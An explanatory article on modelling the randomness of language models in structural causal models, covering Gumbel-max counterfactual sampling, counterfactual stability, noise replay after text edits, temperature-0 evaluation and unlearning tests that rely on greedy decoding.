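# Randomness Inside AI Systems in Structural Causal Models

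## Structural causal models and where chance enters them

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of equations. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and a noise variable, which comes from outside the model and is the only source of chance in that equation. The idea grew out of the equation systems that econometricians wrote in the 1940s and 1950s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a general theory of cause and effect on it, which he summarizes in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013). Epidemiologists and economists use these models to work out the effects of treatments and policies. More recently, AI researchers have applied them to neural networks.

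Many AI systems use chance. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler then picks one at random, so the same question can get different answers. The equations of a structural causal model are deterministic, so a structural causal model of a language model has to represent this chance as a noise variable, and there is more than one way to do so. The choice makes no difference to some questions, but for others, such as whether a particular run would have gone well with a different prompt, it can change the answer from "certainly" to "certainly not".

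### The definition, on a prompt and an answer

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the standard definition. A structural causal model has four parts:

- U, the noise variables, or exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model
- V, the variables that the model explains
- F, a function for each variable in V (its mechanism), which turns the variable's direct causes and its noise into its value
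- P(U), a probability distribution over the noise

Once the noise has a value, so does everything else.

The smallest useful example has two variables. Let X record which of two prompts a language model receives: 1 if the prompt ends with "Think carefully", 0 if it doesn't. Let Y record the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers yes with probability 0.3 under X = 1 and with probability 0.5 under X = 0. The definition has no room for a statement like that, because a mechanism must return a single answer. So the modeller adds a noise variable U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and writes:

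Y = 1 if U < p(X), otherwise Y = 0, where p(1) = 0.3 and p(0) = 0.5.

U falls below 0.3 in 30% of runs and below 0.5 in half of them, so the equation reproduces both probabilities. Anyone who knew X and U would know the answer in advance. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes this as moving the probability from the variable to a new one. He also notes that many different pairs of noise and function can usually reproduce the same probabilities.

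A real language model has the same structure, repeated for every token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) splits each step into two parts. The neural network deterministically maps the text so far to a list of token probabilities. The sampler is a function that takes this list and a noise variable and returns a token, which is added to the text before the next step begins with new noise. A researcher studying only the network's internals can leave out the sampler. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models compensate for disabled layers, treats the input text as the only exogenous variable, which determines every activation inside the network. McGrath and colleagues note that networks with their own randomness require further noise variables for its sources.

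### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The lowest level covers observations, such as what share of the answers were yes among logged conversations with X = 1. The second level covers interventions. The notation do(X = 1) means replacing the mechanism of X with the constant 1 and leaving every other mechanism alone. The interventional distribution is the distribution of answers over fresh runs with that replacement in place. The highest level covers counterfactuals, which concern one run that has already happened. For example, if the prompt ended with "Think carefully" and the answer was yes, a counterfactual question is whether the answer would have been yes without those words.

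Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical example in which the same drug makes a different impression at each of the three levels. In their invented population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

The drug does harm on average, since 25% of patients would survive if everyone were made to take it and 40% would survive if nobody took it. In the survival records, the drug looks beneficial because the patients who took it were mostly the resistant ones: 74% of them survived, against 32% of those who didn't take it. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived with the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, only about 11% would also have survived with the drug. So the doctors were choosing rather well whom to treat, but neither the survival records nor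 a trial of the drug on everyone would have revealed this.

If a tester picks the prompt by tossing a coin, the two lower levels, seeing and doing, give the same numbers. The numbers can differ in logs from real users, who may add "Think carefully" mainly to hard questions. The gap between the upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals, is harder to close and easier to miss. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, observe that research on language models often uses "counterfactual" loosely. They stress that an intervention only yields new samples, which have no connection to the one already in hand. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) contrasts the two levels by time, with interventional questions typically about future outcomes and counterfactual ones about events that have already occurred.

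Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out from what happened which values the noise could have had, and how probable each now is.
2. Action: change the model, by setting X to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the changed model and the updated noise.

*What is a counterfactual?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the steps with a dice game. A player names a number, the dealer rolls a die, and the player wins if the number is within 1 of the roll. Mary names 2 and loses, and the question is whether she would have won with 4. Her loss means the die showed 4, 5 or 6 (abduction). Changing her number to 4 (action) makes her win on a 4 or a 5 and lose on a 6, so her chance of winning would have been 2/3 (prediction). That is higher than the 1/2 chance that naming 4 gives in a fresh game, because her loss ruled out rolls of 1,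 2 and 3.

The post then considers a dealer who picks which hand to roll with based on the number the player names. Had Mary said 4, this dealer would have used the other hand, making it a different roll. Her loss is no evidence about how that roll would have landed, so the chance that she would have won goes back to 1/2. Yet the casino's logs would look exactly the same with either dealer, no matter how many players were sent in or which numbers they were told to name.

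### One pair of probabilities, three answers

The same problem is worse in the prompt example. Suppose the run had X = 1 and the answer was yes. Would the answer have been yes under X = 0? The three models below all give yes with probability 0.3 under X = 1 and 0.5 under X = 0.

The equation above applies a single threshold to the shared noise U. The observed yes means that U was below 0.3. Setting X to 0 raises the threshold to 0.5, so U is still below it and the answer would still have been yes with probability 1.

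Another model keeps the rule for X = 1, but under X = 0 it gives yes when U is 0.5 or higher. Half of all values of U qualify, so the probability of yes under X = 0 is still 0.5. The observed yes again means that U is below 0.3, where the new rule always gives no, so the probability that the answer would still have been yes under X = 0 is 0.

Alternatively, each prompt can have its own noise variable, independent of the other's. The observed yes then gives information only about the noise for X = 1, so the probability under X = 0 is 0.5, the same as in a fresh run.

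Bareinboim and colleagues use much the same device as the opposed threshold in a medical setting. In the first of their two models, a coin flip alone determines whether a patient recovers. In the second, the coin's effect is reversed for untreated patients. In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so a trial finds no effect. But a patient who died after treatment would also have died without it in the first model, and would certainly have lived without it in the second.

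Sorting runs by how they would answer under both prompts makes this clearer. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that a yes/no output can depend on a yes/no input in only four ways. However complicated the noise is, it can only switch at random among these four. The three models divide the runs as follows.

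| Model | Always no | Always yes | Yes only under X = 1 | Yes only under X = 0 | Chance the observed yes would have stayed a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Opposed threshold | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The four shares must add up to 1. The shares of runs with a yes answer under X = 1 must add up to 0.3, and those with a yes answer under X = 0 must add up to 0.5. These three equations don't determine all four shares, and the share of always-yes runs, s, can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The counterfactual probability is s/0.3, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. In all three models, the words "Think carefully" lower the rate of yes answers by 20 percentage points. But the share of runs in which switching the prompt would flip the answer is 0.2 with the shared threshold, 0.5 with independent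 noise and 0.8 with the opposed threshold.

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. The probability that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause is not identifiable here, but Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest possible limits on it. If yes has probability 0.3 under X = 1 and 0.5 under X = 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so they rule nothing out. Swapping the two probabilities raises the lower limit to 0.4, and with 0.9 under X = 1 and 0.1 under X = 0 it is about 0.89. So when a prompt has a very large effect, we can conclude, even with no assumptions about the noise, that a particular yes probably would not have happened without it. Beckers makes the general point with a toy language model and two probabilities p < q, though the full range from 0 to 1 is only possible when p + q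 is at most 1. Above that, some runs must produce yes under both prompts.

Tian and Pearl also show that the gap would close under an assumption they call monotonicity, which says that the change never pushes any individual case in the unexpected direction. In the prompt example, this would mean that removing "Think carefully" never turns a yes into a no. The column "Yes only under X = 1" would then be empty, and the answer must be 1, as it is with the shared threshold. An epidemiologist may have biological grounds for assuming that exposure to a toxin never protects anyone. The assumption is harder to justify for a prompt, since rewording could easily push some runs toward yes and others toward no.

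### Why more testing does not help

Running the system a million times under each prompt would estimate the 0.3 and the 0.5 precisely, but all three models predict those numbers. Telling the models apart requires seeing the answers to both prompts under the same noise, and each run shows only one. The statistician Philip Dawid raised this objection in 2000. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) endorses it, saying that any claim about how the noise under one intervention relates to the noise under another is in principle untestable. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) uses an example from Dawid in which the counterfactual depends on a quantity that neither observation nor a randomized trial can reveal.

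Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, another model matches it on all observations and experiments but differs on a counterfactual. There are exceptions where no chance is involved. A language model at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most probable token, is roughly one. Its output depends only on its prompt, so, as Beckers says, we can answer a counterfactual question about a different prompt by running the model on that prompt.

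At any higher temperature, the counterfactual needs an assumption that can't be derived from the data. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats this assumption as a choice the analyst makes, separate from what observation and experiment have established. Ravfogel et al. and Chatzi et al. both make that choice by adopting the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Beckers prefers to leave the chance inside the mechanism, without adding a noise variable.

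Measuring more can still help a little. Gresele and colleagues show that data on a second cause of the same outcome can rule out some models that fit the data on the first cause, because a model of the first cause must combine with a model of the second into one model. An AI system, unlike a patient, can also be inspected directly. McGrath and colleagues remark that researchers know the causal model of a neural network with complete certainty, down to individual parameters, and can read every variable. Inspecting the sampler means looking at where its random numbers come from.

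### Pseudo-random generators and seeds

The random numbers a program uses usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Its starting number, called the random seed, determines the whole sequence. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 3, this gives 2, 13, 4, 7 and so on, and dividing each by 16 gives 0.125, 0.8125, 0.25 and 0.4375. Starting again from 3 gives the same numbers. Real generators do this with far larger numbers. The seed may be a constant in the program or something arbitrary, such as the time on the computer's clock.

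Beckers describes a common way to turn such a number into a token. The program lists the tokens in a fixed order, adds up their probabilities until the total exceeds the random number, and outputs the token it has reached. If the only tokens are yes and no, this method is the same as the shared threshold. With seed 3, the first number is 0.125, and the answer is yes under either prompt.

That settles the matter in favour of the shared threshold only if the other prompt would have used the same random number. If the program uses one extra number when the prompt is X = 0, the answer depends on 0.8125 and is no. Chatzi and colleagues face this problem when they edit an answer partway through and let the model continue. Reusing the seed isn't enough, because the original and edited inputs contain different numbers of tokens, so they store the generator's state at every step. Beckers has a more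 basic objection. If the seed is the time of day, then what the model would have said depends on whether one also imagines asking on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, and hardly anyone who asks the question cares about that. The code shows how the machine produced the answer it gave, but someone still has to define "the same chance" for a run that never took place.

### Where chance enters an AI system

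Chance enters through the sampler, but also earlier, during training. Training usually starts from random initial weights and takes the examples in random order. Some training methods also switch off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, a technique called dropout. Once training ends, the outcomes of these random choices are fixed and are the same for every user of the model.

Hardware also adds some chance. Processors that sum many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, even at temperature 0.

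An agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task over many steps, also calls tools and acts on an environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sampling, tool errors, timeouts, retry rules, API configuration and environment delays among the causes of differences between trials. It notes that most benchmarks don't measure these causes separately.

Together these sources visibly affect benchmark scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent's score on a single pass through a benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, so considerable variation remains after the sampler's randomness is turned off. The paper warns that an improvement from 31% to 33%, measured on one run each, may be due entirely to chance.

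In a structural causal model, each of these sources gets a noise variable, and the outcome of an agent's run is a function of the task and the noise from training, sampler, hardware, tools and environment. To answer a question about how the run could have gone differently, we have to specify which noise variables keep their original values. For "Would this agent have succeeded with a clearer prompt?", we normally hold the training noise fixed, because the question is about this agent and not another one from the same recipe. It is much less obvious whether a web search that timed out in the real run should time out again in the imagined one. The sources may also be dependent, although many methods assume they are independent. For example, a single overloaded server can slow down two tools at once, and a model with independent noise for each tool would not represent that connection.

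## Sampling text at a chosen temperature

A language model that writes a page of text makes hundreds of random choices, and every choice changes the text from which the next one starts. Chatzi and colleagues write each step i, with its network and its sampler, as three equations, starting from the prompt S₀:

- Dᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁). These are the network's probabilities.
- Wᵢ = h(Dᵢ, Uᵢ). The sampler picks a token, using the noise Uᵢ.
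- Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Wᵢ. The new token makes the text longer.

The steps repeat until the sampler picks a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. Training fixes f, but the sampler h and the noise U still have to be chosen. Many pairs of h and U reproduce the probabilities in Dᵢ but imply different counterfactuals, as the three models of the yes/no answer did. Chatzi and colleagues use one such pair, the Gumbel-max sampler.

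### The Gumbel-max sampler

At each step, this sampler draws a separate random number G(t) for every token t in the vocabulary and picks

W = the token t with the largest log D(t) + G(t).

The numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, with nine in ten of its values between about −1.1 and 3. To generate each number, a program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u).

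This method picks each token with the right probability. The quantity −log u behaves like the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. If each token gets its own such waiting time, divided by D(t), then probable tokens tend to have shorter waits, and each token has the shortest wait with probability proportional to D(t). The token with the shortest wait also has the largest log D(t) + G(t), because that sum is minus the logarithm of the wait.

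Statisticians had known the Gumbel-max trick for decades before *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposed it as a causal mechanism for studying whether patients would have survived under a different treatment policy. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, also uses a form of it. The standard routine in its *topk_topp_sampler* divides each token's probability by a random waiting time and picks the largest result, which is equivalent to the race. The programmers chose this routine because the usual library function makes the graphics processor and the main processor wait for each other, not for any causal purpose.

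### Temperature multiplies the noise

The network's raw output is a logit ℓ(t) for each token. The program divides the logits by the temperature T and then turns them into probabilities, so D(t) is proportional to exp(ℓ(t)/T). This means that log D(t) equals ℓ(t)/T minus a constant, and since the constant is the same for every token, it can't affect which one wins. The sampler therefore picks the token with the largest

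ℓ(t)/T + G(t).

Multiplying all of these sums by T leaves their order alone, so the winner is also the token with the largest

ℓ(t) + T × G(t).

A higher temperature gives the noise more influence on the output, and at temperature 0 the noise has no effect. The distribution of G is the same at every temperature. We can therefore treat T as a setting of the mechanism that we can intervene on, and G as exogenous, like the rest of the noise. To ask what a finished run would have produced at another temperature, we change T and keep the run's values of G.

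Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the noise in one run is −0.3, 1.5 and 0.4. The last two columns give ℓ(t) + T × G(t).

| Token | Logit | Noise | Sum at T = 1 | Sum at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Third | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The noise in this run strongly favours the second token. It outweighs the first token's higher logit at T = 1 but not at T = 0.5. The two sums are equal when 2 − 0.3T = 1 + 1.5T, which gives T = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. This run produces the second token above that temperature and the first token below it.

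Often we know which token came out but not the noise. The question then has a probability for an answer, and de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, prove the formula it needs. If two sets of probabilities p and q share the same Gumbel noise, both give token k with probability

1 / (1 + the sum, over every other token i, of the larger of pᵢ/pₖ and qᵢ/qₖ).

With logits 2, 1 and 0, the second token has probability 0.245 at T = 1 and 0.117 at T = 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 0.114 of sampling it at both temperatures. So among runs that produced the second token at T = 1, about 47% (0.114/0.245) would also have produced it at T = 0.5, and the rest would have produced the first. A fresh run at T = 0.5 produces the second token only 12% of the time. The two percentages differ because the token observed at T = 1 is evidence about the noise.

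In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use the multiplier to show students a better version of their own essay that still resembles what they wrote. A student's essay comes with no record of noise, so they infer noise with which a language model would have written it, a technique they take from Ravfogel and colleagues. Then they ask the model for an improved version and replay the noise, scaled by the multiplier. A larger multiplier makes the new text more like the original, because the replayed noise makes the student's own words more likely to be chosen, whereas with fresh noise it would make the text more varied. On a set of student summaries, replay raised the similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56 (identical texts would score 1) in a model with no special training, though it didn't help the rewrites reach the intended grade. The main experiments used multipliers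 of 0.1 and 0.05, so the rewrites show what the model would have written with both a different prompt and a much lower temperature.

### Counterfactual stability

The main attraction of the Gumbel-max sampler is a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler produced token i when the probabilities were p, and we ask what it would have produced had they been p′. A sampler is stable if, for every other token j,

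p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ implies that the counterfactual token is not j.

In words, the outcome can change only to a token whose probability grew by a larger factor than the observed token's did. If there is no such token, the outcome stays the same.

Since i won in the real run, log pᵢ + Gᵢ was at least log pⱼ + Gⱼ. For j to win in the imagined run, log p′ⱼ + Gⱼ must exceed log p′ᵢ + Gᵢ. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ, so j can't win unless its probability was multiplied by a larger factor than i's.

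When there are only two outcomes, stability implies the monotonicity assumption, so in the earlier prompt example an observed yes would certainly have stayed a yes. With three or more tokens, stability rules out some outcomes but does not determine the probabilities of the rest. Calculating those requires a specific sampler, such as Gumbel-max. Lowering the temperature multiplies a token's probability by a larger factor the higher its logit is, so under stability, if a lower temperature changes the sampled token, the new token must have a higher logit.

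Inverse-transform sampling is not stable. It adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order until the total passes a random number u. This amounts to laying the tokens end to end along the line from 0 to 1 and picking the one on which u lands. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and u is 0.79. The second token covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so the sampler picks it. An edit to the prompt then changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, so the second token covers 0.3 to 0.75. With the same u, the sampler now picks the third token, even though the second token's probability grew by half and the third's by only a quarter.

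This happens because the first token's interval shrank and the later intervals shifted left, while u stayed the same. The Gumbel-max sampler would certainly have kept the second token, because its probability grew by the largest factor of the three.

The order of the tokens also matters. Oberst and Sontag show this with four outcomes whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, where the observed outcome is the second. With the outcomes in their natural order, the counterfactual outcome is the third, even though the third has become less likely and the second is as likely as before. If the last two are swapped in the list, the counterfactual outcome is the fourth instead. In a language model, this order is just the numbering of the vocabulary, and hardly anyone would want the counterfactual answer to depend on that.

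This is a decent argument for Gumbel-max over inverse-transform sampling, but it rests on intuition, since any given token is equally likely under both samplers. Chatzi and colleagues concede that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. Beckers would drop the noise variable altogether. We can't determine the right sampler from the code either. vLLM offers a faster alternative to its standard routine, but the two are documented only as statistically equivalent, so they may produce different tokens. If the code defined the counterfactual, switching to the faster routine would change what past prompts would have produced, even though the probabilities stayed the same.

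### Replaying the noise after an edit

With a sampler in place, Chatzi and colleagues can regenerate an answer after changing part of it. Their algorithm treats the positions of the answer as follows:

1. Before the edit, it copies the original tokens.
2. At the edit, it inserts the new text.
3. After the edit, it runs the network on the changed text, recreates the noise that the original run used at the same step, and picks the token with the largest sum.

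The algorithm saves the state of the random number generator at each step and recreates the noise from it. Each state takes about 16 integers in the PyTorch library, while saving the noise would take one number per vocabulary token, and vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens. The result is deterministic because the saved states fix every remaining choice.

Saving a single seed would be simpler still, but it supplies the wrong noise when someone edits the answer partway through. In one illustration, the model answers a question about its favourite colour with "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." Someone changes "blue" to "purple" and feeds the question and the first five words of the answer back in. The next token is the sixth of the answer, but a generator restarted from the seed supplies the noise that originally picked the first. Every later token also gets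 noise from five places earlier (counting each word as a token), which is no better than fresh noise. With the saved states, the sixth token gets its original noise, and the answer continues "It is the color of lavender." Editing only the question wouldn't cause this mismatch, provided that the program draws random numbers only for the tokens it generates.

A milder version of the problem remains even with saved states. If a passage in the new text means the same as in the old text but is one token longer, all the later noise is off by one. De Mijolla and colleagues point out that noise tied to positions has this weakness because similar answers often contain the same words in different places. Their sampler ties noise to tokens instead. After each step, it redraws the noise only for the token just chosen and rescales the rest so that every probability stays exactly right. They built it to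 make a model answer reworded questions consistently, and it did so at every temperature above 0. Ordinary sampling would have needed roughly half the temperature to be as consistent.

Most deployed models also discard improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their total probability passes p. Chatzi and colleagues can build either method into their causal model by restricting the choice to the remaining tokens, but they lose the guarantee of stability.

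For example, let k be 2 and let three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the second token observed. An edit changes the probabilities to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. The second token's probability is still 0.3, but it now ranks last, so the sampler removes it. The first token can replace it even though the first token's own probability fell.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses the same sampler for a language model that controls an outside system. In this setup, the edit changes the user's instruction, and a separate equation describes the outside system's response to the model's actions.

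### Stories, chat answers and invented people

Chatzi and colleagues tried their algorithm on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In their main example, Llama wrote a short fantasy story at temperature 0.9. Captain Lyra searches for the Golden Isle, which grants a wish to whoever finds it. When she reaches for its gold, the island fades, leaving her alone and full of regret. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest.

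With fresh noise, the story departed from the original within a few words and became a tale about eternal youth. Reusing the original noise kept the next sentence and the start of the one after it word for word the same. In that version, Maeve then wishes for her lost love to return, he does, and the story ends happily. Other edits varied widely in their effect. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story, while renaming the ship brought in a rival captain who defeats Lyra.

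If we accept the Gumbel-max sampler, we can conclude from the replay that the name made the difference between a sad ending and a happy one in this run. To test whether the model generally gives happier endings to captains called Maeve, we'd need many stories under each name.

The larger experiment measured how close the regenerated text stays to the original. Chatzi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and had each model answer them. They made two edited versions of every answer, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second half, which gave 4,000 edited outputs per model. They then regenerated everything after the edit, once with fresh noise and once with the original noise, and measured the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the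 result back into the original text. The original noise gave a smaller edit distance for both models at every temperature they tried. The same was true with top-k and top-p sampling, even though the guarantee doesn't cover them. In a further test on Llama, inverse-transform sampling with shared noise also gave a smaller edit distance than fresh noise, but the improvement was smaller than with Gumbel-max.

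These results are not very surprising. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that a token-level counterfactual always makes the observed token more probable than it would otherwise be, as happened above when 12% became 47%, so the method will produce similar texts. The experiment shows that this effect is strong enough to persist over whole answers, even though one changed token can change everything after it. It can't show that the model would actually have written the similar text, since we have nothing to compare it with.

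The third experiment tests for bias. Chatzi and colleagues asked each model for census records of invented people, which list age, sex, race, occupation, income, education and a few other attributes in a fixed order. This produced 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. The researchers then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the original noise. They also ran a version that changed sex but held fixed every other attribute listed before income, to separate the direct effect of sex on income from effects that pass through attributes such as occupation.

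In Llama's records, most men would have had the same or a lower income had they been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income had they been men. The researchers call this effect moderate. Comparing the median incomes of men and women would not have revealed it, because the two were equal. In Ministral's records, changing the race of American Indian or Native Hawaiian people to any other race raised their education, and changing the race of Asian Americans lowered it.

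The average change in income doesn't depend on the choice of sampler. Given enough runs, changing the sex in many records and regenerating them with fresh noise would give the same average with any sampler. But whether most individuals' incomes would have stayed the same or moved in a certain direction depends on how outcomes pair up under shared noise, so another sampler with the same probabilities could give different shares.

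Language models also react to almost any change in their input, and no choice of noise can fix this. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Merely paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference is not statistically significant, so the effect of swapping gender isn't by itself evidence of bias. They recommend comparing every such edit with a harmless one of the same size. The census experiment has no such comparison. The Lyra story shows why one would be useful, since renaming the ship altered the plot about as much as renaming the captain. Still, general sensitivity should raise incomes as often as it lowers them, so a shift that lowers men's incomes and raises women's is harder to explain this way. With so few records, though,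 I wouldn't rely much on the size of that shift.

### Turning sampling off

It is simpler to set the temperature to 0, which multiplies the noise by 0 and leaves nothing to hold fixed. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark that tests methods for explaining AI decisions. Such a method might estimate how much an applicant's race affected a model's decision about a CV. Checking the estimate requires pairs of texts that differ only in the applicant's race and whatever it affects. Toker and colleagues produce these pairs with a structural causal model. Its equations set attributes such as race, education and work experience, and the language model GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from those values. To make a counterfactual, they change one attribute, recompute the ones that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

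With sampling on, the second text would also differ because of its token noise, which Toker and colleagues' causal model doesn't include. They could neither record that noise nor hold it fixed, so the pair would fail Pearl's definition of a counterfactual, in which all noise keeps its value. The pair would also fail by ordinary standards, because changing one attribute often produced an entirely new story that shared few words with the first. Chatzi and colleagues show that token noise can be recorded, but only by someone who controls the sampler, and GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers. Toker and colleagues mention two alternatives, controlled sampling and averaging over many sampled counterfactuals.

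At temperature 0, however, each combination of attributes yields only one text, and the texts are generic, repetitive and unlike human writing. The researchers therefore reintroduce randomness in a form they can record. They give GPT-4o a randomly chosen persona, with details such as hobbies and motivations, and a randomly chosen template, which is an outline taken from a real text. Both count as noise variables and stay the same when an attribute changes. The CV dataset has 990 personas and 1,235 templates, which allows more than 1.2 million different texts for each combination of attributes.

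The benchmark also gives a reason not to judge counterfactuals by how little they change the original text. On an earlier benchmark, where people had written the counterfactuals by editing restaurant reviews, the best explanations came from asking a language model to make similar edits. On LIBERTy, that approach did worse than looking up a similar existing text with the changed attribute. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a text, which differs from working out what the process behind the text would have produced.

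Switching sampling off suits this benchmark, which studies how models judge the texts and not how GPT-4o writes them, but it is much less suitable for studying a model's own writing. De Mijolla and colleagues note that always taking the most probable token is widely thought to make answers worse, which is why providers usually set a temperature above 0. A test at temperature 0 therefore examines a system that few people use, and its output can still vary because rounding on shared hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Such a test can also badly misrepresent the size of an effect. If a new prompt raises the probability of yes from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer at temperature 0 flips from no to yes, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves the answer at yes.

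## Editing a model's internals when its output is sampled

The counterfactuals so far changed the text or the temperature, but not the network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, do change the network. They might disable a layer or rewrite a stored fact, then see how the output changes. Many treat the network as a structural causal model and leave out the sampler. This makes their measurements cleaner, but it can be quite misleading about how an edit affects the text users read.

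### The prompt as the only source of chance

In a study of disabled layers, McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". In their causal model, the prompt alone determines each layer's activations (the numbers it passes on). The intervention do(A = a′) replaces one layer's output A with a′, that layer's output on a different prompt, and the later layers run as usual.

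McGrath and colleagues measured the effect on the logit of the token that originally ranked first, relative to the average logit. When the edit was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop, although the model was trained without dropout. The effect varied so much with the randomly chosen replacement prompt that they averaged over 15 replacements, but they never sampled a token.

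This is a sensible design for finding where a network retrieves a fact. Both it and the simpler test of whether the top token changes are less suitable for measuring how much an edit changes the model's behaviour. Suppose two tokens share all the probability at some step, and consider three possible edits.

| Probability of the first token | Does the top token change? | Change in the gap between the two logits | Fall in how often the model samples the first token |
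|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.55 | No | 2.0 | 35 points |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | 0.08 | 2 points |
| 0.9999 to 0.999 | No | 2.3 | 0.09 points |

Looking only at the top token, like testing at temperature 0, misses the first edit and exaggerates the second. The logit gap ranks those two correctly but makes the third edit look the biggest, even though that edit affects fewer than one run in a thousand. Following a single logit, as McGrath and colleagues do, can also mislead, because if the rival token's logit falls by the same amount, the odds between the two tokens don't change.

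Small effects also accumulate over a text. If the edited model has a 2% chance of picking a different token at each step, given that the text so far is the same, then only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of 100-token texts will be unchanged. But at temperature 0, an edit that lowers the top token's probability from 0.90 to 0.88 at every step would never change the output.

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model's weights so that it stops revealing certain facts, and researchers usually test them with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, report that such tests falsely indicate success. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose scoring the most revealing of k sampled answers instead. If a forbidden answer still has a 2% chance, greedy decoding won't show it,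 but the probability that it appears at least once in 64 samples is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply with k on three benchmarks, for almost every method and setting. One reason is that often only the first token of the secret is improbable, so once the sampler picks it, the model completes the rest with high probability.

One example question was which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. With greedy decoding, models edited by three methods gave irrelevant answers, one of them a prayer. But in 64 samples, each edited model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once. A model retrained without the material to be forgotten did too, so at least some of these leaks may be lucky guesses. Greedy tests ranked the methods in much the same order as sampling did, so they seem adequate for choosing between methods, but much less so for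 deciding whether a model has forgotten something.

### What the edited model would have written

We can estimate everything above by running the edited model with new noise. It's harder to say what a particular sentence would have been if the edited model had written it, because that depends on the noise used to sample the original. Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random number generator, but most texts have no such record. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore infer the noise from the text. Their causal model treats the network's weights as variables, so an edit is an intervention on the weights that leaves the Gumbel noise unchanged.

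For each token of the sentence, the inference goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on the preceding text to get the logits ℓ(t).
2. Draw the winning sum. The observed token must have had the largest sum of logit and noise. Whichever token wins, this largest sum follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of exp(ℓ(t)) over all tokens.
3. Draw the sum for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, cut off so that the result stays below the winning sum.
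4. Subtract each token's logit from its sum, which leaves the noise.

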